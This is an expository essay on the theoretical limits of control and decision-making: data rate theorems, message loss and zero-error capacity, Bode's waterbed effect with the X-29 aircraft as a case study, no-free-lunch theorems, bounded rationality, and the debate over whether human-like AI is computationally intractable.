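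A system with several variables can grow in some directions and shrink in others. Its eigenvalues, $\lambda_i$, are the growth factors in these directions. In its general form, the data rate theorem requires

$$R > \sum_{|\lambda_i| \geq 1} \log_2 |\lambda_i|.$$

For example, a system with growth factors of 2, 1.5 and 0.5 needs more than $1 + 0.58 = 1.58$ bits per step. The direction with factor 0.5 adds nothing because errors there shrink on their own. Gupta and Murray outline the proof in *Lecture Summary*, tracking the volume of the uncertain region instead of the width of an interval.

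Above this threshold, the theorem guarantees that stabilisation is possible if messages arrive intact and the disturbance is bounded. Gupta and Murray note that any margin is enough, though a small one allows large errors. With $\lambda = 1.5$ and $\Omega = 1$, two bits per step keep $x$ within 0.8 of the target and one bit keeps it within 2, but at an average of 0.6 bits the same formula gives about 48. More bits can't reduce this bound below 0.5, because the controller can't correct a disturbance before it happens. Conant and Ashby found the same limit for regulators that respond only to errors.

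The threshold is often low. When a uniform stick one metre long stands upright on a finger, small deviations grow about 46-fold every second. Keeping it upright therefore takes at least 5.5 bits of information per second, and a stick a quarter as long takes at least 11. Some of the estimates Sayood reports for the information rate of a single nerve fibre are hundreds of times higher. When people drop a short stick, something else, such as slow reactions, is therefore a more likely cause than a lack of information.

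*Topological Feedback Entropy and Nonlinear Stabilization* (Nair, Evans and colleagues, 2004) extends the theorem to nonlinear systems, whose growth factors vary from place to place. It defines the rate at which a system generates the information needed to control it, and proves that a controller can keep the system in a chosen region only if data arrive at least that fast, and that any faster rate is enough. It also shows that a chaotic system need not be hard to regulate, using the example of the tent map, a rule that repeatedly stretches and folds the interval from 0 to 1. Following the map's exact path takes one bit per step, but keeping it inside the interval takes no information, because the rule never sends a point outside.

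The theorem also depends on which values the disturbance can take. Sahai and Mitter mention a system with a growth factor of 4, which should need two bits per step. But if the disturbance is always exactly $+1$ or $-1$, one bit is enough, because the controller only has to learn which of the two occurred.

### One bit per step, for ever

Sahai and Mitter also give a worked example of a controller that never fails. The growth factor is 3/2, the disturbance is never larger than 1/2, and $x$ starts at zero. The sensor sends one bit per step, which shows only whether $x$ is positive. The controller subtracts 3/2 if $x$ is positive and adds 3/2 otherwise.

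Suppose $x$ is between 0 and 2. Multiplying by 3/2 gives a number between 0 and 3, and the disturbance widens the range to between $-1/2$ and $3\tfrac{1}{2}$. Subtracting 3/2 then leaves $x$ between $-2$ and 2. The same argument works with the signs reversed when $x$ is negative. Since $x$ starts inside this range, it never leaves.

This system is unstable, the disturbance never stops, and the controller receives only one bit at a time. If the task allows deviations of up to 2, the system never fails, even if an opponent who can see everything chooses each disturbance. If the task allows only 1.5, every one-bit controller fails under some sequence of disturbances, but a two-bit controller can still succeed. Limited information and constant disturbance are therefore not enough to make failure inevitable, though the example assumes that every bit arrives.

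### What happens when messages go missing

*Almost Sure Nonobservability and Unstabilizability of Unstable Noisy Linear Plants* (Matveev and Savkin, 2005) proves that control breaks down if some messages never arrive, even when conditions are otherwise easy for the controller. The sensor measures the state perfectly, a single message can carry the exact value, and the sensor finds out at once when a message is lost. The controller has unlimited memory and may even have a list of all future losses. But each message has at least some fixed chance of being lost, such as one in a thousand, whatever has happened before it. The system also receives a new random disturbance at every step, independent of the earlier ones and drawn from a continuous range.

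Under these conditions, the deviation almost surely eventually exceeds every limit, whatever the controller and however small the disturbances. Smaller disturbances only delay the large errors.

The proof depends on long runs of lost messages. If each message has at least a chance $p$ of being lost, any block of $n$ messages has a chance of at least $p^n$ of being lost entirely. However small $p^n$ is, an endless series of blocks almost surely contains such a run, for every length $n$. During the run, the controller has only old information, so it can shift the range of likely deviations but can't narrow it, while the instability and new disturbances keep widening it. As the run gets longer, the chance that $x$ is still within any fixed limit falls towards zero.

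A long run of losses can take a very long time to appear. The next table shows the average wait for the first run of each length, and how large an initial deviation of one millimetre grows by the end of the run, ignoring new disturbances. It assumes a growth factor of 3/2, 100 messages per second and independent losses.

| Losses in a row | Deviation at the end | Average wait, 10% lost | Average wait, 50% lost |
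|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.6 mm | 19 minutes | 0.6 seconds |
| 10 | 5.8 cm | 3.5 years | 20 seconds |
| 15 | 44 cm | 350,000 years | 11 minutes |
| 20 | 3.3 m | 35 billion years | 5.8 hours |

With 10 per cent loss, ten losses in a row take about 11 billion steps on average, or 3.5 years. A system that can tolerate a deviation of half a metre will certainly fail, but probably not within any period that matters to its owner. With 50 per cent loss, the same system would fail within the hour, although the theorem applies equally to both cases.

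The theorem does not apply to a stable system, such as the marble in a bowl. Matveev and Savkin point out that small disturbances cause only small deviations in such a system, even if every message gets lost. The theorem therefore supports Wallace's conclusion only for unstable cognitive processes, and he assumes that most of them are unstable.

### Two ways round the theorem

Matveev and Savkin name two ways to avoid their conclusion. One is to limit the number of messages that can go missing in a row. Suppose the growth factor is 3/2, the disturbance is at most 1/2, and each message that arrives carries the exact state. If no more than two messages in a row ever go missing, the controller can keep the deviation within 2.375 indefinitely. Adding a second unreliable link makes long runs of missing messages rarer, but it doesn't create such a limit, because both links can still fail together.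 Ruling out long runs requires a guarantee that some message will get through.

The other option is to accept a weaker kind of stability, which requires the average size of the deviation, or the average of its square, to stay finite but doesn't require the deviation itself to stay within a limit. Large errors still happen, but they are rare enough to keep the average finite.

Whether the system counts as stable can depend on which average one chooses. Sahai and Mitter show this with an example in which deviations grow by a factor of 3/2 at each step and the link loses half its messages. Each message that arrives lets the controller cancel everything except the latest disturbance, so a large deviation requires a run of losses. A run that is one message longer is half as likely but makes the deviation 3/2 times as large, so it contributes $\tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{3}{2} = \tfrac{3}{4}$ as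 much to the average. The sum of these contributions is therefore finite.

Each loss multiplies the square of the deviation by 9/4, so successive contributions to the mean square error grow by a factor of $\tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{9}{4} = \tfrac{9}{8}$. The mean square error therefore increases without limit, although the mean error in the same system stays bounded. If the link loses only 10 per cent of messages, the factor for the square falls to 0.225, and both averages stay bounded.

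More detailed messages wouldn't help, because each one already contains the exact state. The problem is that deviations grow faster than long runs of lost messages become rare. At 50 per cent loss, deviations above a given size are only about three times as common as deviations above twice that size, compared with about fifty times at 10 per cent loss.

These averages assume that the controller can make a correction of any size. Real muscles and motors have a maximum force, and Sahai and Mitter note that stability is then possible only if the deviation has a strict limit. For example, suppose the largest possible correction is 3/2 and the disturbance is at most 1/2. Once the deviation exceeds 4, it keeps growing even if the controller applies the full correction and the disturbance helps as much as it can. A rare large error then causes a permanent loss of control, and a finite average no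 longer describes the machine's behavior. A more useful measure is how long the machine is likely to run before the deviation crosses that point.

### Three grades of reliability

A link that loses messages can have a high ordinary capacity and still be useless for strict control. If it carries ten-bit messages and loses half of them, its ordinary capacity is five bits per step. Shannon's coding theorem shows that below this rate, a sender can make errors as rare as desired by accepting a long enough delay. But the sender can't rule errors out, because any number of messages in a row may be lost, so the link's zero-error capacity is zero.

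Zero-error capacity is the highest rate at which a link can carry information with no chance of error. It can be positive even when the link is noisy. Suppose a link carries digits from 0 to 9, and noise sometimes changes a digit to one of its neighbours. A sender who uses only 0, 3, 6 and 9 can still send two bits per digit without error, since no received digit could have come from two of them.

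Sahai and Mitter introduce a third measure, anytime capacity, because control needs something in between. An old mistake about the state of an unstable system has effects that grow by a factor of $\lambda$ at every step. The controller therefore has to keep revising its estimates of the past, and the chance that an old error remains has to fall faster than its effects grow. A link has anytime reliability $\alpha$ at a given rate if the chance of an error in any message more than $d$ steps old is at most

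$$K \, 2^{-\alpha d},$$

where $K$ is a constant. The anytime capacity for $\alpha$ is the highest rate at which the link achieves this. A higher $\alpha$ means that errors disappear faster, and the rate can't exceed the ordinary capacity or need be lower than the zero-error capacity.

With a growth factor of 3/2, the mean square error stays finite only if $\alpha$ is more than $2\log_2 1.5$, or about 1.17. A link that loses half its messages can't reach that value, because the chance of losing the last $d$ messages is $2^{-d}$, so $\alpha$ is at most 1. An $\alpha$ of 1 is still enough to keep the mean error finite, since the threshold for that is only about 0.58.

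| Capacity | Chance that a message is wrong | What it allows if it is high enough |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | As small as desired, given enough delay | An undisturbed system returns to its target |
| Anytime | Falls exponentially with the message's age | A disturbed system keeps a finite average error |
| Zero-error | Exactly zero after a finite delay | A disturbed system never exceeds a fixed limit |

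In 2007, Matveev and Savkin extended their theorem from lost messages to noisy links in general. Boche, Böck and Deppe restate the result in *On the Semi-Decidability of Remote State Estimation and Stabilization* (2021). If the zero-error capacity is below the threshold in the data rate theorem, the error is almost surely unbounded. If it is above the threshold and the disturbances are bounded, a suitable design almost surely keeps the error bounded. When the sensor can see what the controller received, the threshold applies to the zero-error capacity with that feedback, which can be higher.

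For links with a finite set of symbols and independent noise at each step, Sahai and Mitter find only two possible outcomes. Either a controller can keep the deviation within a fixed limit forever, or the probability of a deviation falls only slowly with its size, as in the example with lost messages. *Control Capacity* (2017) gives a similar result for unreliable actuators, the parts that carry out corrections. If the random variation in an actuator's effect has no limit, its zero-error control capacity is zero, and even perfect information about the state is not enough to guarantee control.

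It may also be hard to tell which case applies. Boche and colleagues prove that any algorithm for confirming that bounded control is possible will miss some combinations of system and noisy link for which it is. An engineer can still prove that a particular design works, as Sahai and Mitter did with their one-bit controller.

### When is failure certain?

These theorems prove eventual failure only for an unstable system that runs forever, with random disturbances that never stop and a link on which each message has at least some fixed chance of being lost. The message-loss condition is a special case of a more general one, that the link's zero-error capacity is below the system's threshold. Under these conditions, the deviation will eventually exceed any limit, whatever the controller, though this could take billions of years.

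No test can confirm the assumption about losses, because a link that has never lost more than four messages in a row may still lose five. Some theorists therefore describe a link by what it can do, without assigning probabilities. *A Nonstochastic Information Theory for Communication and State Estimation* (2011) uses this approach and finds that whether errors stay bounded again depends on zero-error capacity. *Bounded State Estimation over Finite-State Channels* (2020) applies it to links whose behaviour depends on their past, and finds that a link with a positive error-free rate can keep the error bounded if the system's threshold is low enough. *Zero-Error Feedback Capacity for Bounded Stabilization and Finite-State Additive Noise Channels* (Saberi, Farokhi and Nair, 2021) gives a matching condition for control. Whether failure is certain can therefore depend on whether the engineer's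 model allows endless runs of losses.

The theorems also establish a minimum error, but most of it depends on the link. In the example with a growth factor of 3/2, going from one bit per step to two reduces the largest deviation from 2 to 0.8. No link can reduce it below 0.5, because the controller can't foresee disturbances. If the task allows a deviation of 1, this remaining error never counts as a failure. On a link that loses messages, deviations must also exceed any fixed limit with some minimum frequency, but a more reliable link lowers that frequency.

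If a controller's data rate is at or below the threshold, then whatever its design, some sequence of disturbances will push the deviation past any limit. Above the threshold, no sequence can do this to the one-bit controller as long as its assumptions hold. Each theorem covers one system with one kind of disturbance, so the theorems don't show that every design must do badly on some kind of demand.

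The equations also leave out the option of slowing down or stopping, since their growth factor stays the same however many messages go missing. A driver in fog can slow down or stop, but a pilot who loses all instruments in cloud has to keep flying.

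## Why does guarding against one disturbance expose a system to another?

A controller with enough information to keep a system stable can still cope much better with some disturbances than with others. The American engineer Hendrik Bode showed in 1945 that, for a large class of feedback loops, suppressing disturbances at some frequencies always amplifies them at others. Control engineers call this the waterbed effect, because pushing down one part of a waterbed raises another.

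### Bode's integral

A crosswind that rises and falls over a minute is a low-frequency disturbance, and rapid buffeting is a high-frequency one. Engineers measure frequency in radians per second, with $2\pi$ (about 6.28) radians to a full cycle. A loop's sensitivity at a given frequency is the factor by which it multiplies a disturbance at that frequency. Without feedback, the factor is 1. Feedback that halves the disturbance gives a sensitivity of 0.5, and feedback that doubles it gives a sensitivity of 2.

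Feedback can make a disturbance worse because corrections take time. Suppose a driver always reacts half a second late. If the wind pushes the car from side to side once every 20 seconds, the delay hardly matters. If it does so once a second, the correction for a swing to the left arrives when the car is already on the right, and pushes it further right. The driver could ignore quick swings, but telling a quick swing from a slow one takes time, which delays the useful corrections too.

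Bode's integral gives the exact balance:

$$\int_0^\infty \ln|S(j\omega)|\,d\omega = \pi \sum_i \mathrm{Re}(p_i)$$

Here $|S(j\omega)|$ is the sensitivity at frequency $\omega$. The $p_i$ are the unstable poles, which give the rates at which uncorrected deviations grow. With a pole of $p$, a deviation grows as $e^{pt}$. When a pole is complex, only its real part counts.

A stable loop has no unstable poles, so the integral is zero. The logarithm is negative where feedback suppresses disturbances and positive where it amplifies them, so the negative and positive parts of the integral must cancel. For example, a loop that halves disturbances across a band 10 radians per second wide could balance this by doubling them across another band of the same width. With an unstable plant, the integral is positive, so amplification must outweigh suppression.

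*The Waterbed Effect on Quasiperiodic Disturbance Observer* (Muramatsu, 2025) gives a version of the integral for controllers that act in steps. If the controller needs at least one step to respond, the average of $\log_2|S|$ over all frequencies equals the sum of $\log_2|\lambda_i|$ over the unstable growth factors. This sum is also the minimum number of bits per step given by the data rate theorem.

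The law holds only if the closed loop is stable, linear (doubling a disturbance doubles the response), and unchanging in its behaviour over time. This simple form of the law also requires a loop with one input and one output whose response dies away faster than $1/\omega$ at high frequencies. A controller that corrected errors at a rate proportional to their size, with no other lag, would not meet this last condition and would suppress disturbances at every frequency. But real actuators lag, and if the correction rate is 1 per second and the actuator has a lag of a tenth of a second, the loop amplifies every disturbance above about 2.2 radians per second.

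### Why the amplification can't be spread thinly

In *Respect the Unstable*, a lecture to control engineers, Stein (1989) treated Bode's integral as a conservation law and called the conserved quantity "dirt". A designer who reduces disturbances at one frequency digs a ditch there and has to pile the dirt at other frequencies, where disturbances are amplified. The obvious reply is that the range of frequencies is infinite, so the dirt could be spread very thinly. Halving disturbances across 10 radians per second would then amplify them by only 7 per cent across the next 100.

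In the printed version, Stein (2003) explains why the dirt cannot be spread in such a thin, even layer. The loop would have to respond very precisely across the whole range, which no physical system does. Above some frequency, which Stein calls the available bandwidth, metal bends, computers sample too slowly and engineers no longer know exactly how the hardware behaves. If only 20 radians per second remain for the dirt, the same ditch amplifies disturbances in that range by 41 per cent.

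Feedback also passes on errors in its own measurements. At each frequency, the sensitivity to disturbances and the sensitivity to measurement noise add up to one (as complex numbers), so a loop that suppresses disturbances almost completely follows its sensor's errors almost completely. Leong and Doyle (2016), in *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing*, derive a minimum for the worst amplification of this noise when a person balances a stick. With a reaction delay of $\tau$, it is

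$$e^{\tau p}$$

whatever the brain does with the signals. They take 0.3 seconds as a typical delay. For a uniform stick one metre long, the minimum is then about 3.2, and for a stick a quarter as long it is about 10. This supports the earlier suggestion that people drop short sticks because they react slowly, not because they lack information. Where the person looks matters too. Watching a point a third of the way up the stick, instead of one near the top, multiplies the minimum by almost six.

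### The X-29

The X-29 was an American research aircraft with forward-swept wings. Its designers deliberately made it slightly unstable at supersonic speeds, because a stable aircraft needs a tail that pushes down to balance it, which wastes lift. At subsonic speeds the point where lift acts moved forward, which made the instability severe. Stein gives an unstable pole of up to 6 radians per second, at which a small pitching error doubles about every 0.12 seconds. A pilot can't control such an aircraft for long without a computer.

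Stein estimated the best that any computer could do from Bode's integral alone. He assumed an ideal sensitivity curve that rises in proportion to frequency up to $\Omega_1$, the limit of good performance, stays flat at a peak $M$ up to the available bandwidth $\Omega_a$, and equals 1 beyond that. The integral of its logarithm has two parts:

$$\Omega_1(\ln M - 1) + (\Omega_a - \Omega_1)\ln M = \pi p$$

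Solving for the peak gives

$$M = \exp\left(\frac{\pi p + \Omega_1}{\Omega_a}\right).$$

With $p = 6$, $\Omega_1 = 3$ and $\Omega_a = 40$ radians per second, the peak is about 1.73. If the aircraft were neutrally stable ($p = 0$), the peak would be 1.08, so nearly all of the amplification comes from the instability.

A high peak leaves little room for error. Military specifications required a phase margin of 45 degrees, meaning that the loop should stay stable even if its signals arrived an extra eighth of a cycle late. Stein's best realistic version of the curve achieved 35 degrees. Guaranteeing 45 degrees would, by his formula, have required an available bandwidth of about 82 radians per second, twice what he thought the aircraft had. The design teams had argued for years about what the others were doing wrong before they accepted that nobody could meet the specification. The Air Force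 and NASA flew the aircraft under a relaxed specification, and the two X-29s made 374 test flights between 1984 and 1992.

### How firm was the number?

The result depends heavily on $\Omega_a$, which Stein estimated from the hardware. He chose 40 radians per second because he thought the fuselage began to bend at about that frequency and the flight computer could not reliably handle faster signals. In *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral*, Grauer, at NASA, checked this value against the aircraft's documents and six detailed models. He found that 40 was appropriate but that Stein's reasons were wrong, because the first bending modes started at about 70 radians per second and the computer was fast enough.

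The actuators and the control law were the real constraint. In the model that Grauer examined most closely, the actuators and basic controller gave an available bandwidth of about 25. Adding the sensor and the filters that keep structural vibration out of the loop cut it to 16. Lead compensation, which makes the controller respond partly to how fast a signal is changing, then raised it to 40. Grauer's analysis shows that available bandwidth depends on the controller as well as the hardware, whereas Stein had described it as fixed by the hardware before anyone designs a controller.

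Bode's integral held exactly. At all three stages of the model, Grauer's numerical integration gave 9.5872, which is $\pi$ times the unstable pole of 3.0517. But the peak depends heavily on how $\Omega_a$ is estimated. Grauer also fitted Stein's formula to the peaks in all six models, with separate fits for the average trend, the best case and the worst case. The table applies these fits to the design point, $p = 6$, which is slightly more unstable than any of the six models.

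| Basis of the estimate | $\Omega_1$ | $\Omega_a$ | Peak sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stein's estimate | 3 | 40 | 1.73 |
| Slowest part of the actuator alone | 3 | 20 | 2.98 |
| Grauer's fit, best case | 3.52 | 29.5 | 2.13 |
| Grauer's fit, average | 1.94 | 21.4 | 2.64 |
| Grauer's fit, worst case | 1.19 | 17.3 | 3.18 |

The fitted values describe what particular controllers achieved, so they are weaker evidence of a limit on all controllers. Two of the models had almost the same unstable pole, about 5.1 and 5.2, but their peaks were 2.7 with the main digital controller and 2.0 with the simpler analogue backup. Part of the amplification with the digital controller therefore came from its design.

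Grauer wanted to use the method on the X-59, a NASA aircraft built to make a quieter sonic boom. Its worst unstable pole is about 3.1, half the X-29's, which should make it easier to control. But its structure starts to bend at about 33 radians per second, which leaves less room for lead compensation. An estimate from the hardware, with $\Omega_a = 25$, predicted lower peaks than Grauer found in 203 models of the aircraft at different speeds and heights. His fit to those models looked worrying, but the gain and phase margins he calculated directly were acceptable for the aircraft, whose project had set lower requirements than the generic military ones. A high peak removes a guarantee about these margins, but they can still be adequate. Grauer concludes that Stein's method gives useful insight but is too imprecise for design.

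This trade-off can lead more directly to an accident when the control surfaces can move only so fast. Stein points out that this limit reduces the available bandwidth for large movements, so a controller that copes with small disturbances can lose control after a large one. A prototype of the Saab Gripen, another unstable aircraft, crashed on landing in February 1989. When Stein gave his lecture that December, the official findings were not yet out, but the press blamed how the control laws behaved when the surfaces reached their maximum speed.

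### Beyond linear loops

Some controllers avoid the waterbed effect. Muramatsu analyses one that stores the last cycle of a repeating disturbance, such as the vibration of a rotating machine, and uses it to cancel the next. With suitable settings, it suppresses the repeating disturbance without amplifying anything else. Muramatsu attributes this to the time delays in the design. However, his integral has the same value that Bode's formula gives for any loop whose response falls off only as $1/\omega$. Avoiding the effect therefore also depends on the loop having no further lag, and an extra lag in the machine could bring the amplification back.

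Another option is to use a nonlinear controller. *Frequency Domain Design of a Reset-Based Filter* (Hosseini, 2025) describes the waterbed effect as a limit on linear, time-invariant controllers and reports that many studies have overcome such limits with reset control. A reset controller sets part of its memory back to a chosen value when a condition is met. Linear controllers can't do this, and Bode's integral doesn't apply to reset control.

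A more general limit still holds, but it concerns information. *Stationary and Ergodic Properties of Stochastic Non-Linear Systems Controlled over Communication Channels* (Yüksel, 2015) extends Bode's formula to a class of nonlinear systems by replacing sensitivity curves with entropy. The result is a minimum channel capacity, much like the one in the data rate theorem. It doesn't show that suppressing one kind of disturbance must amplify another.

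### Robust yet fragile

The physicist Jean Carlson and the control theorist John Doyle proposed that the same kind of trade-off occurs in engineering and biology. Their theory, highly optimised tolerance, holds that design or natural selection makes complex systems robust to the disturbances they usually meet and very fragile to unusual ones. Carlson and Doyle (2002), in *Complexity and robustness*, call these features "inevitably intertwined".

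The main illustration in Carlson and Doyle's *Highly Optimized Tolerance* is a forest on a square grid. Each site either holds a tree or is empty, and a spark burns the tree it hits and every tree connected to it. Carlson and Doyle plant trees one at a time, always choosing the site that most increases the number of trees expected to survive a fire, given where sparks usually land. This produces a dense forest divided by firebreaks. After an average fire, more than 90 per cent of the grid still holds trees, far more than in a random forest.

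Firebreaks take up land, so the best design puts many of them where sparks are common and few where sparks are rare. Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002), in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, solve a continuous version of the model and find that where sparks are eight times rarer, the best patches are four times as large. If the weather changes and sparks start to land there, each fire burns four times the area. One tree growing in a firebreak can also join two patches. In a random forest, moving the sparks makes no difference on average.

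But much of this fragility comes from the forester's choice to maximise average yield, which counts one fire that burns a thousand trees the same as a thousand fires that burn one each. Newman and colleagues repeated the calculation for a risk-averse forester, who gives large losses more than proportional weight. On a grid of 128 by 128 sites, the average yield fell from 0.904 to 0.900, or to 0.888 with stronger risk aversion, and the risk of losing the whole forest disappeared. They expect such designs to be less vulnerable to gaps in firebreaks and changes in where sparks land, because the largest patches are smaller, but they did not test this. They also note that the loss of yield could be larger in other models.

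The forest model is a weak basis for a general law. Carlson and Doyle state that it isn't a realistic model of any particular system. In the version that Newman and colleagues solve, fires above a given size are about 32 times as common as fires above ten times that size, whereas in records of real forest fires the ratio is about three.

Nayak, Salim and colleagues (2008), in *A Test of Highly Optimized Tolerance*, looked for the pattern in three mathematical models of cell division and found that the fragile mechanisms were targets of cancer drugs in clinical trials. This result is useful but doesn't establish a trade-off, because a system can have fragile parts that don't result from robustness elsewhere. Establishing a trade-off would require evidence that strengthening the fragile parts weakens something else.

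Alderson and Doyle (2010) make the claim more precise in *Contrasting Views of Complexity and Their Implications For Network-Centric Infrastructures*. They call a property of a system robust if it stays the same under a stated set of disturbances, so calling a whole system "fragile" means little without naming the property and the disturbance. They present Bode's integral as the most explicit law of this kind, alongside Shannon's limit on communication and Turing's on computation. They concede that these laws rest on largely unrelated assumptions and don't yet form a single theory. For most complex systems, "robust yet fragile" therefore describes a common pattern that has not been proved to be unavoidable.

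### No free lunch

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, prove a trade-off that doesn't require a feedback loop. All methods that search for a good option by trying options one after another perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems.

For example, a driver is looking for a parking space in three streets, A, B and C, but has time to check only two. Each street either has a space (1) or doesn't (0), so there are eight possible situations.

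| A, B, C | Check A, then B | Check B, then C |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | fails | fails |
| 1, 0, 0 | succeeds | fails |
| 0, 1, 0 | succeeds | succeeds |
| 0, 0, 1 | fails | succeeds |
| 1, 1, 0 | succeeds | succeeds |
| 1, 0, 1 | succeeds | succeeds |
| 0, 1, 1 | succeeds | succeeds |
| 1, 1, 1 | succeeds | succeeds |

Both methods succeed in six of the eight situations, and so does every other way of choosing two streets. Using the first street to decide where to look next doesn't help, because whatever the driver finds there, exactly half of the remaining situations have a space in any given unchecked street. The general proof also relies on the fact that what has been checked gives no information about what hasn't. It counts only how many options a method tries, not how long the method takes to choose them.

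The usual objection is that real problems are not spread evenly over all the possibilities. Suppose C is next to a stadium and never has a space. Four situations remain, and checking A and B succeeds in three of them, while checking B and C succeeds in two. Most things people search, including streets, have regularities like this that a good method can use.

Wolpert and Macready accept that no practitioner faces an even spread of problems, but reply that a regularity helps only if the searcher knows about it and builds it into the method. If the driver knows that there is a stadium but not which of the three streets it is on, the two methods again do equally well, each succeeding seven times in twelve. The theorem still holds if one averages over all possible distributions of problems. Wolpert and Macready later conclude in *Coevolutionary Free Lunches* that a search method needs knowledge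 of its problem to do better than chance.

This reply is correct, but it doesn't answer the objection for anyone who has such knowledge. Drivers learn where stadiums are, and evolution has had a long time to fit animals to their surroundings. One can still ask what justifies assuming that past regularities will continue. Wolpert (2012), in *What the no free lunch theorems really mean*, traces the original theorems to David Hume's doubts about reasoning from past to future. Those doubts apply to every prediction, and they give no particular reason to expect a system to fail in the environment it was built for.

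Two methods with equal average performance can also differ greatly in their worst cases. Wolpert and Macready point out that one method may beat another by a lot on a few problems and lose to it only slightly on many others. Someone who mainly wants to avoid disasters would have good reason to prefer the first method, even without knowing which problems will come up. The theorem also doesn't set a minimum rate of failure. A driver with time to check all three streets will find a space if there is one, whatever order they check them in.

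## Do limits on computation and knowledge force errors?

The driver looking for a parking space could miss one only because there was no time to check the third street. Herbert Simon, an American social scientist, built a theory of choice around such shortages. The classical theory assumes that a rational agent picks the action with the highest expected utility, the average value of its possible results weighted by their probabilities. As Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020) recount in *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, Simon objected that this calculation takes more resources than real agents have. He thought they "satisfice" instead, taking an option that is good enough. Choice under such limits is called bounded rationality.

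### The best affordable error rate

Satisficing leaves open how good is good enough. Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun answered this by putting a price on information processing. Their agent starts with a habit, $p_0$, which gives the probability of each action if it doesn't think at all. Thinking lets it move to a better set of probabilities, $p$, but each bit of information costs $\lambda$. The agent maximises

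$$\sum_a p(a)\,U(a) \;-\; \lambda \sum_a p(a) \log_2 \frac{p(a)}{p_0(a)}.$$

The first sum is the expected utility. The second measures in bits how far the agent has moved from its habit. The best policy is

$$p(a) = \frac{p_0(a)\,2^{U(a)/\lambda}}{\sum_b p_0(b)\,2^{U(b)/\lambda}}.$$

Suppose a driver comes to a fork where only one road leads to the destination, and the correct road varies from trip to trip. The correct road is worth 1 and the wrong road 0, and a driver who doesn't think takes each road half the time. The best policy then takes the correct road with odds of $2^{1/\lambda}$ to 1.

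| Price per bit | Error rate of the best policy | Value of the best policy | Value of never erring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 0.585 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 20% | 0.661 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 5.9% | 0.772 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 0.9001 | 0.9 |

If each bit of information reduces the value of a trip by 0.5, a driver who never errs needs a full bit every trip and is left with a value of 0.5, the same as from tossing a coin. The best policy uses only 0.28 bits per trip and takes the wrong road one time in five.

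With any positive penalty on information, the best policy still makes some errors, because removing the last few would add more to the information penalty than it would save in errors. The error rate falls as the stakes rise. If the penalty for taking the wrong road is 20 instead of 1, and the penalty per bit of information is 0.5, the odds of taking the right road rise to $2^{40}$ to 1, and the best policy errs less than once in a trillion trips.

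This is the same Boltzmann distribution that Wallace uses, but in Wallace's model more resources mean a higher temperature. Here, the difficulty of processing information takes the place of temperature, so an agent that can process information more easily has a lower temperature and makes fewer errors.

Whether the wrong turn is a dysfunction depends on the standard used. If natural selection had shaped the driver when each bit of information took this much effort to acquire, it would have favoured the policy that errs one time in five, so Wakefield would find no dysfunction. An engineer whose specification requires the right road would record a failure on one trip in five. The error is inherent as long as the stakes and the effort per bit stay the same, because avoiding it takes more effort than it is worth. But if the driver acquired 0.28 bits and still went wrong 30 per cent of the time,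 the extra ten percentage points would be a bug, since a better use of the same information would remove them.

The formula also assumes that finding the best policy takes no computation. Rich and colleagues quote an objection by Gerd Gigerenzer and others, who point out that every constraint added to an optimisation problem makes the mathematics harder. An agent too limited to work out the best action may be even less able to work out the best compromise between accuracy and effort. Defenders of the approach reply that agents use rules of thumb to choose their rules of thumb. If so, the agent's real error rate may be well above the one in the table.

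### Problems that take too long

Some problems are hard because the work grows exponentially with their size. Suppose a lorry driver has to choose parcels from a pile so that their total weight is exactly the permitted load. Each parcel can be loaded or left behind, so 30 parcels allow about a billion combinations. A computer that checks a billion combinations a second needs one second for 30 parcels, 37 years for 60 and 39 billion years for 90.

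Cleverer methods are much faster than this, but their running time still grows exponentially on the hardest cases. The parcel problem is NP-complete, so a fast method for it would give fast methods for thousands of other problems for which none is known. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. If they are right, any program that always finishes quickly must give a wrong answer, or no answer, for some piles of parcels.

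The lorry driver may never come across such a pile. If every parcel weighs a whole number of kilograms and none weighs more than 50, then 90 parcels can have at most 4,500 different total weights. A program can go through the parcels one by one, listing the totals they can reach, in about 400,000 steps. The problem is exponentially hard only when the weights are long, unrelated numbers. It is even easier for a driver who will accept a load a few kilograms short of the limit.

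Choosing the action with the highest expected utility is also intractable in general, and Rich and colleagues examine three theories of how minds cope. In the first, people optimise within their resources. In the second, they rely on a toolbox of simple rules, and in the third, the mind consists entirely of specialised modules. According to all three, evolution produced a mind whose tasks are easy enough for it to carry out. Rich and colleagues prove that finding such a mind is itself intractable, so each theory moves the difficulty from the individual to evolution without removing it.

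This proof is a good objection to treating "evolution did it" as a full explanation, but it is weaker evidence that minds must fail. It concerns a method that would find a suitable mind for any environment, while evolution had to deal only with the environments on Earth and didn't have to find the best solution in any of them.

### Can a machine learn to be human-like?

Iris van Rooij, who also worked on the evolution paper, used the same kind of mathematics with other colleagues in *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science* (2024). They claim to prove that creating systems with human-like cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable", and conclude that any AI systems built in the short run are at best "decoys".

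*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) describes and disputes the argument by van Rooij and colleagues. They imagine an engineer who can collect as many examples as they want of situations and what people do in them. The engineer has to find a program below a certain length that chooses a fitting behaviour noticeably more often than chance. This is a low standard for human-likeness, which makes a proof that it can't be met more impressive.

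The proof starts from a problem already known to be intractable. Given a stream of examples, the task is to tell whether a short, fast program predicts them perfectly or no short program does appreciably better than chance, with a guarantee that one of the two is true. A learning method that always met the engineer's standard would solve this problem. One could run the method on the examples and test the resulting program on new ones, and if it beat chance, a perfect program must exist. Since the problem is intractable, no such learning method can be fast.

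Guerzhoy objects that the examples in the informal argument are records of human behaviour, but those in the proof can come from any source that a computer can sample efficiently. The proof therefore shows only that no fast method can learn everything, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s. Human behaviour is highly structured. For example, a record of chess games contains almost no illegal moves.

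Guerzhoy shows that something must be wrong with the proof by replacing human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The proof would then imply that no machine can learn to classify these photographs, but a neural network did so in 2012. It would also rule out learning to tell dark images from bright ones.

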